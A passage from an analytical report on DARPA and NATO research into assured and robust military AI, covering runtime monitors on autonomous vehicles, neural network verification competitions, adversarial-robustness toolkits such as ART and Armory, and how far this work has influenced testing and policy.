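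*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) uses an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself, with networks acting as its sensors. The property might be that the aircraft will stay within 2 metres of the centre line for the next ten seconds, and the assurance case might require 99 per cent confidence in this. In clear weather the measure might be 99.9 per cent, so the aircraft carries on. If it falls to 97 per cent in fog, the claim no longer has enough support, and the aircraft slows down until the measure recovers.

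A measure like this is only as good as the model that produces it, and *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* lists assurance of the measures themselves as future work. How an assurance argument should change in real time was also an open question. Updating the numbers is relatively easy, but they won't necessarily fall if the vehicle meets a hazard that the argument leaves out.

Researchers also produced an assurance case for BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle that follows pipelines on the seabed and avoids obstacles such as rocks and plants. According to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024), they identified the hazards and argued that the risk from each was as low as reasonably practicable. This standard lets engineers accept remaining risk if reducing it further would cost far more than the reduction was worth.

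### Demonstrations on a taxiway, on land and under water

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes tests on three kinds of vehicle at the end of the programme's 18-month first phase. Teams from Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the company SGT worked with Boeing on an aircraft that had to follow a taxiway's centre line and avoid obstacles. They used a flight simulator and a small test aircraft.

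In the live exercise, the assurance software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When the researchers added noise to the camera images or covered the view, the software detected the problem and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. The Collins team also simulated a defect in the learned component, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* lists the parts of the demonstration as several monitors of different kinds, a formally checked model of the system's design and an assurance case linked to that design.

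On land, HRL Laboratories worked with the US Army on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. Its laser scanner measures the distance to thousands of points, and learned software classifies each one as ground or obstacle. The researchers first calculated the circumstances in which the AI might behave unexpectedly, then simulated them to confirm that they led to unsafe behaviour. Finally they put the software on the vehicle, which had to follow a planned path around obstacles. A monitor measured how far the vehicle departed from the mathematical model behind the proofs, because a proof about the model is no longer valid for a vehicle that behaves differently.

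Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected equipment on the seabed without a map. It completed in one mission what would normally take several, and used much less time and energy. These results show that the vehicle was more useful, but they are not evidence that it was safe.

DARPA's account does not include the number of test runs, missed obstacles or false alarms for any of the three vehicles. The demonstrations therefore show that the methods can work on real machines in situations the researchers chose, but not how often the methods would fail. Sandeep Neema, the programme manager, said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology. The second phase was to cover larger systems, more kinds of hazard and changes in the environment, and to improve how vehicles respond when something goes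 wrong.

Collins later applied the same approach to avoiding mid-air collisions. In the demonstration Cofer describes, a network and a simpler backup program each plan a route away from another aircraft. The monitor predicts where both aircraft will be, assesses each plan and selects one. The researchers tested the system in ordinary encounters, with a moving storm and with a deliberately defective network.

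In 2023 Cofer still expected the most ambitious uses to take a long time. He judged that engineers could already justify using a simple network even in the most safety-critical functions, if it had a few well-defined numerical inputs. They could also use networks where a failure would have only minor effects. But he thought complex networks, including those that interpret pictures, could not yet meet the requirements for critical functions. Machine learning is most useful for interpreting pictures, so these networks matter most to the armed forces.

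### What verification tools can handle in 2026

An annual competition shows how far formal verification has come since then. Taylor Johnson, who worked on Vanderbilt's part of Assured Autonomy, helps organise it. Entrants' programs receive networks and statements about them, and have to prove each statement or find a counterexample within a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, since a false proof of safety is worse than no proof. The table shows some of the networks listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

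| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Average time allowed for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, for avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 15 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Image classifiers with 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
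| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes |

Tools for verifying small neural networks have improved greatly. When researchers first checked ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn, some proofs took days and others never finished. The organisers of a competition for verification tools now allow about two minutes for each proof.

The winning program in the previous year's competition proved 1,493 statements and found counterexamples to another 1,082, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

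The size of a network is a poor guide to what a tool can prove about it. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but some of the competition's problems about it let only a single pixel change. Vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, are hard to verify even when tiny. Kaulen and colleagues report that the two in the competition have only two or three layers and label about 60 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. The statements to be proved about them let each colour value change by only one step out of 255. No network in the competition comes close to the billions of parameters in a large language model.

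In the taxiing problem, researchers make a vision-based controller easier to verify by joining it to a second network that generates pictures of the taxiway from four numbers. Two of these give the aircraft's position and heading, and two describe the surroundings. The verification tool then has four inputs to consider instead of thousands of pixels. The resulting proof covers every picture the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but a real camera may produce others.

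Rounding causes a further difficulty, because many tools treat numbers as exact while computers round them. In 2025 the organisers found inputs that violated a safety statement on one machine but not on another. For 2026 they fixed which software is used to check counterexamples, so that others can repeat the result, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that cases very close to a limit remain ambiguous. A vehicle's designer would therefore want a margin between the proved bound and the real limit, as in the worked example, where the output is at most 1.1 and the limit is 1.2.

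### What ANSR and AI Quantified try to add

DARPA has since started two programmes that approach the problem differently. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies explicit rules to facts. DARPA (2022) explained in its call for proposals that neural networks lack transparency and robustness, while engineers can give assurance for rule-based programs, but these cope badly with real-world uncertainty. ANSR is meant to combine the advantages of both.

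For example, a reconnaissance drone's network might classify an object in the middle of a lake as a truck. A rule that trucks do not float would make the drone flag the result as doubtful and take another picture. Engineers can inspect the rule and prove that the drone always applies it. But the rule works only on the network's output. If the network mistakes a truck on a road for a shed, the drone will apply its rules correctly to a misidentified object.

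Several groups from Assured Autonomy joined the new programme. Vanderbilt, Berkeley, Collins and the research institute SRI are working on its assurance framework, according to DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023). Their job is to gather evidence that a system is correct and to estimate the risks of particular missions. DARPA planned three phases, starting in computer games and ending with a live exercise in which an autonomous system carries out a whole reconnaissance mission.

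The second programme, AI Quantified, seeks a different kind of guarantee for generative AI, including language models. Its researchers try to predict mathematically how well a model will perform on tasks it hasn't been tested on. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* cites these models' sensitivity to wording as a reason not to rely on test scores alone.

The call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, researchers predict performance on specific problems, and their predictions must be within 5 per cent of the test result. If a model scores 80 per cent, the prediction must lie between 76 and 84. At the next level, they predict performance on classes of problems, such as logical reasoning. At the highest, they work out which model design suits a given class. DARPA planned two 18-month phases and assumed a January 2025 start,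 so the programme should run until early 2028.

The teams that test the theories are separate from those that develop them. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the company's role of checking the theories' predictions on full-sized models and with deliberately difficult questions. These checks guard against accepting a theory that works only on the small models its developers used.

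An accurate prediction of average performance would be valuable, but it is weaker than a proof about every input. A model correctly predicted to be right 99.9 per cent of the time still gets one answer in a thousand wrong, and the theory may not identify which. That error rate could be acceptable for sorting reports but not for steering an aircraft. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, a year into the work, Shafto said there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment", though he saw promising ways forward.

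### NATO's judgement and how it has aged

At the STO meeting, IST-160, specialists could not say how to verify AI that keeps adapting to data. According to Granak and colleagues, the specialists judged that the amount and complexity of the code had "exceeded any formal analysis capability". They also thought that AI had no overall theory and that its developers worked case by case. They wanted a person to be able to step in, but recognised that this would slow the system's reactions.

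Granak and colleagues were no more optimistic in their 2022 chapter on command and control. They describe AI as a heuristic process, one that works by rules of thumb, with "no current means to verify the output". They suggest that understanding better how people and machines interact could ease the problem, and list verification and validation among the subjects that need more research.

The STO's maritime research centre has taken a more practical approach. In *Modelling and Simulation Tools for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Maguer, Tremori and Been (2019) distinguish between meeting a specification and being fit for purpose. An underwater vehicle may follow its specified route exactly and still be useless for finding mines if the specification ignored strong currents. Simulation can help test for both, and it costs less than sending a vehicle to sea for every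 test. But like DARPA's simulation tools, it can find failures without proving that none remain.

IST-160's judgement was too sweeping even in 2018, because researchers had already proved safety properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The judgement is even less accurate for conventional software. Ladner and colleagues describe research on verifying traditionally designed systems as extensive and successful, and AI models can now write some of the proofs.

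These proofs do not verify neural networks. The code that runs a network is fairly short, and a proof could show that it multiplies and adds without crashing, but not that the weights lead the network to recognise an oncoming aircraft. The specialists were right that adaptive AI is hard to verify, but the amount of code is a poor explanation. It is hard because a large network creates so many cases and because it is difficult to state what the network should do with a picture.

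AI can help with the first difficulty by writing better verification tools. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, is an example. According to Ladner and colleagues, two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, and it beat tools that other teams had developed over several years. It still relies on bounding outputs and splitting cases, so the computation it needs can also grow very quickly with the number of undecided units. Before any tool can prove that a vehicle's camera software is safe, someone has to state precisely what the software must recognise and under what conditions.

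## What difference has each made to military and civilian practice?

Research on trustworthy AI changes practice only when people outside the research team use it, which can happen in four ways. The armed forces may build a result into equipment in service, such as a drone whose camera software is harder to fool with patterns painted on roofs. Developers and testers may use a tool or dataset. Officials may cite the work in a standard or policy. Researchers may take what they learned into other jobs and committees.

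Use in service would be the strongest evidence of a difference to practice, but armed forces seldom reveal which methods protect their equipment. Downloads and citations are easier to count, but they don't show whether anyone ran the tool or followed the report's advice.

### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox after GARD

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the library of code for attacking and defending models, has the clearest record of use. DARPA deserves only part of the credit. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the programme took an existing IBM library and "made it better".

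IBM has since given ART to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source software. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, IBM's team still leads the development. The company has long had civilian users in mind. With version 1.0, IBM Research extended ART from images to other kinds of data, including tables, which businesses often use.

People and programs have downloaded ART about 1.9 million times, including 27,716 times in one 30-day period, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Automated traffic can inflate such figures. If a developer's computer installed a fresh copy for every test of a program, 50 times a day for 20 working days, it would add 1,000 downloads a month, and 28 such developers would account for the whole 30-day figure. The number of contributors to the code is better evidence of a community. Bringaze,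 a Linux Foundation developer, counted 343 in an undated post.

ART's maintenance has had gaps. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists three critical security flaws in versions up to 1.20.1, which pepy.tech gives as the latest version, released on 7 July 2025. All three are in a component for running tests on Kubeflow, a system that automates machine-learning work. One of them lets an attacker hide a program in a model file and take control of the computer that loads it. This is serious for a test laboratory, which has to open other people's models. Users who never run this component avoid these flaws.

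### Armory and its successor

Armory, GARD's testbed, depended more on DARPA's money. DefenseScoop reported that the agency requested $10 million for GARD in 2024 and nothing for 2025. The original Armory now carries a notice, reproduced by the software index ecosyste.ms, that only teams working on GARD should use it and that others should use a reworked version, which is easier to build into other software. Two Six Technologies developed both versions and publishes its code as Two Six Labs. Two Six Labs' *Armory-library* says the company planned to archive the original in 2024 and stop developing it.

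The new version had only 18 stars in July 2025, according to ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*. Developers use stars to bookmark projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and ART has about 6,000. Armory's developers had changed its code less than two weeks earlier, so they had not abandoned it, but few outsiders were following their work.

Two Six gained a new customer, the Pentagon's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which supplies software for testing AI models. In its *Open source strategy*, Two Six Labs promises the other JATIC teams a new release every quarter. The arrangement gave the company a reason to maintain the testbed after DARPA stopped paying, though with military testers' needs in mind.

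### What reached the US military's testers

JATIC belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon set up in 2022 to speed up the adoption of AI. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) lists eleven tools in JATIC, three of which DARPA had paid to create or improve.

| Tool | DARPA's part | Who develops it now | Form used in JATIC |
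|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | GARD improved IBM's existing library | IBM's team, under the Linux Foundation | HEART, a selection for military testers |
| Armory | GARD paid for the testbed | Two Six Technologies | The reworked library |
| Explainable AI Toolkit | The XAI programme paid for it | Kitware | The toolkit itself |

*Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* says that IBM worked with JATIC to make HEART, the Hardened Extension of ART, for uses such as drones and surveillance. HEART's documentation describes both a selected set of methods that work with JATIC's other tools and an application for people who write little code.

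CDAO wants testers with no AI expertise to get 80 to 90 per cent of the way to a good test. That aim is sensible for routine checks but risky for testing against attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that no automatic procedure can replace a close study of each defence. A novice who runs a standard attack and sees it fail may wrongly conclude that the model is robust.

JATIC is also narrow in scope. CDAO divides testing into four parts: the model by itself, the model within a larger system, the people who use the system, and realistic missions. JATIC covers only the model by itself, partly so that the same tools can serve many missions and systems. It began with software that classifies pictures or finds objects in them. None of the eleven tools performs the kind of formal verification that DARPA supported in Assured Autonomy.

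Other US offices direct people to this work. CDAO's *Testing and Evaluation* recommends JATIC as a resource, and the Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, lists Armory and ART among the tools available to researchers. These listings show that officials know about the tools, but do not name any equipment in service that the tools have helped to test. When Matt Turek of DARPA announced in 2024 that CDAO had received some of the tools, he said that the armed forces could adapt them to their needs, but he did not name any such equipment either.

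A year later, the armed forces still lacked much of what they needed to test AI with realistic attacks. In slides for companies interested in SABER, DARPA (2025) wrote that no defence organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and employing AI red teams, and that the department had no testing ground where such teams could combine digital, physical and computer-network attacks. DARPA was making the case for a new programme, so it had an interest in describing large gaps. But the slides are consistent with JATIC's limited scope, since a tool for testing a model on a computer does not provide a vehicle, a test range or a trained team.

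### From explanation research to a testing kit

DARPA paid Kitware to gather results from the XAI programme into a public collection called the Explainable AI Toolkit. Kitware was soon talking to the Joint AI Center, a Pentagon office that later became part of CDAO, about using the toolkit in testing. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* lists the toolkit as one of the company's two contributions to JATIC. The other, the Natural Robustness Toolkit, alters images to simulate realistic changes in conditions.

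Kitware won a $2.2 million contract to continue work on both toolkits (Kitware 2024), about 3 per cent of the $73.4 million budgeted for XAI from 2017 to 2020. Keeping a research tool usable still requires funding, but it can cost far less than the original research.

Only a small and fairly traditional part of XAI reached testers. *Xaitk-Saliency*, by Hu, Tunison and colleagues, describes software for making saliency maps, which highlight what a model responded to. OpenTeams includes this software in an application for evaluating models. The software does not cover the programme's work on how people form a mental model of an AI system or decide when to trust it.

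Saliency maps may be more useful to testers than to operators. In Haag's meta-analysis, highlighting the factors behind a prediction barely improved people's decisions. But a tester has time to look at hundreds of maps and notice that a classifier keeps responding to the concrete under trucks. The developers can then correct the training data before an analyst sees the system.

XAI's effect on academic research is harder to isolate, and neither the growth of the field nor the spread of the programme's name measures it well. The programme funded eleven teams to build systems and produced many user studies, so it clearly added to the field. Its abbreviation also appears in the title of a planned standard from the engineering association IEEE. But large neural networks gave researchers everywhere a reason to study explanation, and some would have done so without DARPA. The programme insisted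 on comparing people's performance with and without explanations, which was valuable but is also how an experimental psychologist would normally design a study.

### NATO research and NATO policy

For NATO, the most obvious place to look for influence is the alliance's own AI strategy. The 2021 strategy set out six principles of responsible use, and the 2024 revision reaffirmed them, according to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). The principles are:

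- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability
- explainability and traceability
- reliability
- governability, which includes being able to switch off a system that misbehaves
- bias mitigation

Several of these resemble the robustness and accountability that the STO's task group IST-144 had called for. The group finished in 2020, early enough for NATO officials to have drawn on its work. But the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted principles on transparency and accountability in 2019, and a European Commission expert group published similar guidelines that year. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the task group influenced the strategy.

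In 2023, NATO planned to link research to its strategy more directly by using the findings of two exploratory teams to update it. One team studied attacks against AI, and the other studied how to adopt AI faster. Trifiletti reports that the second team's leaders, Eric Bloedorn and Diane Kotras of MITRE, were adapting a method for assessing whether an organisation is ready to use AI, by checking whether it has suitable data, rules, staff and money for maintenance. NATO bodies could use the results to compare their progress. These plans are good evidence that NATO wanted the research, but showing that it changed the strategy would require a passage that NATO's drafters attributed to the teams, or an earlier draft without that passage.

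NATO also set up a Data and AI Review Board to help allies apply the six principles. The European Defence Agency says the board develops practical toolkits and guides their use. A toolkit for reliability would need measures like those in the STO's symposium paper on robustness, so the paper could be useful to the board, though that does not show that the board used it.

Formal standards would give STO research more influence on practice. The European Defence Agency lists NATO's standardisation agreements and quality-assurance publications among the documents that European countries commonly use to develop military systems. If such a document required suppliers to report a system's accuracy in haze or under a specified attack, a ministry could put that requirement in a contract. An STO report cannot impose the requirement because its conclusions are not NATO policy. The 2024 strategy also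 commits NATO to working with international bodies that set AI standards, so STO findings could reach practice through those standards too.

National laboratories can act without waiting for a NATO standard, as the Dutch institute NLR did when it published its own version of the robustness paper. The method that task group HFM-268 tried out with radar-aircraft crews came closer to affecting procurement, but Granak and colleagues do not name a purchase that it changed.

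### Whose work do official documents cite?

The European Defence Agency's papers can be used to test both organisations' influence in the same way. The agency helps European Union countries cooperate on defence, and most of those countries also belong to NATO. Its working group on trustworthy AI published a white paper and several annexes in May 2025. If DARPA's programmes or the STO's reports had become standard references for European defence, one would expect these papers to mention them. CDAO's slides are a useful American comparison.

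| Document | DARPA-funded work named | NATO work named |
|---|---|---|
| White paper's bibliography, 126 entries | None | The 2021 and 2024 AI strategies, but no STO report |
| Annex on properties of trustworthy AI | None | The principles of responsible use, for governability |
| Annex on tools | ART, credited to IBM | None |
| CDAO's slides on testing | ART, Armory and the Explainable AI Toolkit | None |

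NATO policy therefore visibly influenced the European papers, while the STO's research did not. Their only link to DARPA is indirect. The European Defence Agency's *Reference Frameworks and Toolkits Examples Annex* (2025) puts ART first among four open-source tools but does not mention GARD or Armory. The paper it cites for ART dates from 2018, before GARD began, so the citation should not be credited to DARPA.

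The working group often drew similar ideas from other sources. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025) takes its definition of robustness from an ISO/IEC standard on AI terms. The STO researchers adopted a definition with almost the same wording, including the phrase "under any circumstances". Both groups could have taken it from ISO and IEC documents.

The same annex suggests testing reliability on familiar, slightly different and very different data and on inputs altered by an attacker, and checking whether the model's confidence estimates are accurate. These tests overlap heavily with the six conditions in the STO paper, but the annex credits them to a research centre at Georgetown University. The white paper also recommends relying more on runtime monitors, a major subject of DARPA's Assured Autonomy, and its bibliography lists two NASA reports on that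 approach.

### Why a citation is weak evidence of use

The white paper's annex on tools describes its lists as examples and reports no test of ART against the other three programs, so a tool's inclusion does not show that the contributors had tried it. Volunteers from companies, universities and ministries did most of the work on the white paper, and its recommendations do not bind any government. Even a prominent citation in it would not show that a ministry had changed what it buys.

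Procurement guidance can also be too general to affect a contract. The working group proposes that ministries write technical properties into their specifications, assess the risks before the final design review, and choose a way to measure whether each remedy works. The properties annex lists 45 but gives no metric for 14 of them, including predictability and autonomy. For robustness, it calls for measuring errors and simulating attacks but sets no pass mark. A buyer would still need to decide which attacks to simulate and how many errors to allow. Either the STO's survey or GARD's tools could help with that.

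Research can also influence a document without being cited. Contributors to the white paper included staff of TNO and DLR, Dutch and German research institutes. Someone who had learned about a weakness through an STO group could have suggested a test for it without naming the group, especially if the group's report was restricted. A public document is therefore more likely to cite DARPA's open research than an STO study that its readers cannot obtain. For this reason, DARPA's near-absence from the European papers is stronger evidence of limited influence than the STO's, although European authors may prefer European and international sources.

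The CDAO slides have the opposite bias, because an American test office is likely to choose American tools, particularly from companies that already work for the Pentagon. Its list is still better evidence than a bibliography, because CDAO paid developers to adapt the tools and gave government testers access to them.

### People and organisations active in both

MITRE has connected the two research systems directly. It produced data and test scenarios for GARD, and its staff led both NATO exploratory teams. Tien Pham, who helped start the teams, also supported the US Department of Defense's representatives on the STO's information systems panel. Trifiletti does not say whether the same MITRE employees also worked on GARD, but the NATO team on attacks had access to an organisation that knew how DARPA was testing defences.

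This also makes it harder to credit one side with an idea. If a MITRE researcher learns from a GARD experiment that a printed patch works poorly at a distance, and then tells a NATO team to include distance in its tests, both organisations have contributed, DARPA by paying for the evidence and the STO by bringing it to people from other countries. A later NATO document might not mention either organisation's part.

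Allies also cooperate outside the STO. The British government laboratory Dstl, which has led STO work, used methods from DARPA's In the Moment programme in its 2025 trials with military medics. Using DARPA's research is different from receiving its funding, though the calls for XAI and GARD did allow foreign organisations to apply.

Companies provide continuity between American programmes. Kitware moved from XAI to JATIC while also working on In the Moment and AI Quantified, and in May 2026 it announced a $4 million SABER contract. Its staff can apply what they learned about explaining and testing models to attacks on real vehicles. But a small circle of contractors may build the tools, adapt them for testers and then help to find their limits, so independent specialists are still needed to check the results.

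### The main criticisms and the replies to them

Critics can fairly call the STO slow. An exploratory team began its work on the robustness of machine learning in 2015, and the group that followed was due to finish in 2022. A ministry that bought an image classifier in 2018 could not have waited for the findings. The STO's defenders can reply that armed forces keep equipment for decades, so a sound testing method is useful even if it arrives late. This defence applies better to the STO's list of conditions to test than to its advice about particular models, which developers soon replace.

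Its reports can also be general. The survey of robustness measures, for example, leaves readers to choose a pass mark. No single pass mark would suit every use, but a group could still include worked examples for particular uses, with numbers that each nation could adapt.

Outsiders cannot see what the closed reports achieve. Governments may well act on them privately, and officials have good reasons not to publish a weakness in their equipment. But that possibility is not evidence that the research was useful, because it would exist even if the research were useless. A government could provide evidence without revealing the weakness, for example by stating that a named STO report had led it to change a test procedure.

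DARPA's tools have a different problem. They can lapse when a programme ends, and the original Armory is the clearest example. DARPA replies that anyone may copy and improve open code, and ART's licence permits this even if IBM loses interest. A laboratory worried about the flaws in ART could repair its own copy without asking DARPA or IBM.

The right to reuse code has mattered less in practice than having someone to maintain it. ART has the backing of IBM and the Linux Foundation, while Armory and the Explainable AI Toolkit received new funding from JATIC. A small defence ministry can download all three for free, but it needs staff who can install them, adapt the attacks to its own models and recognise a misleading result. An STO group could help its members share that work, for instance by having one country maintain the tests while others supply images of their own terrain.
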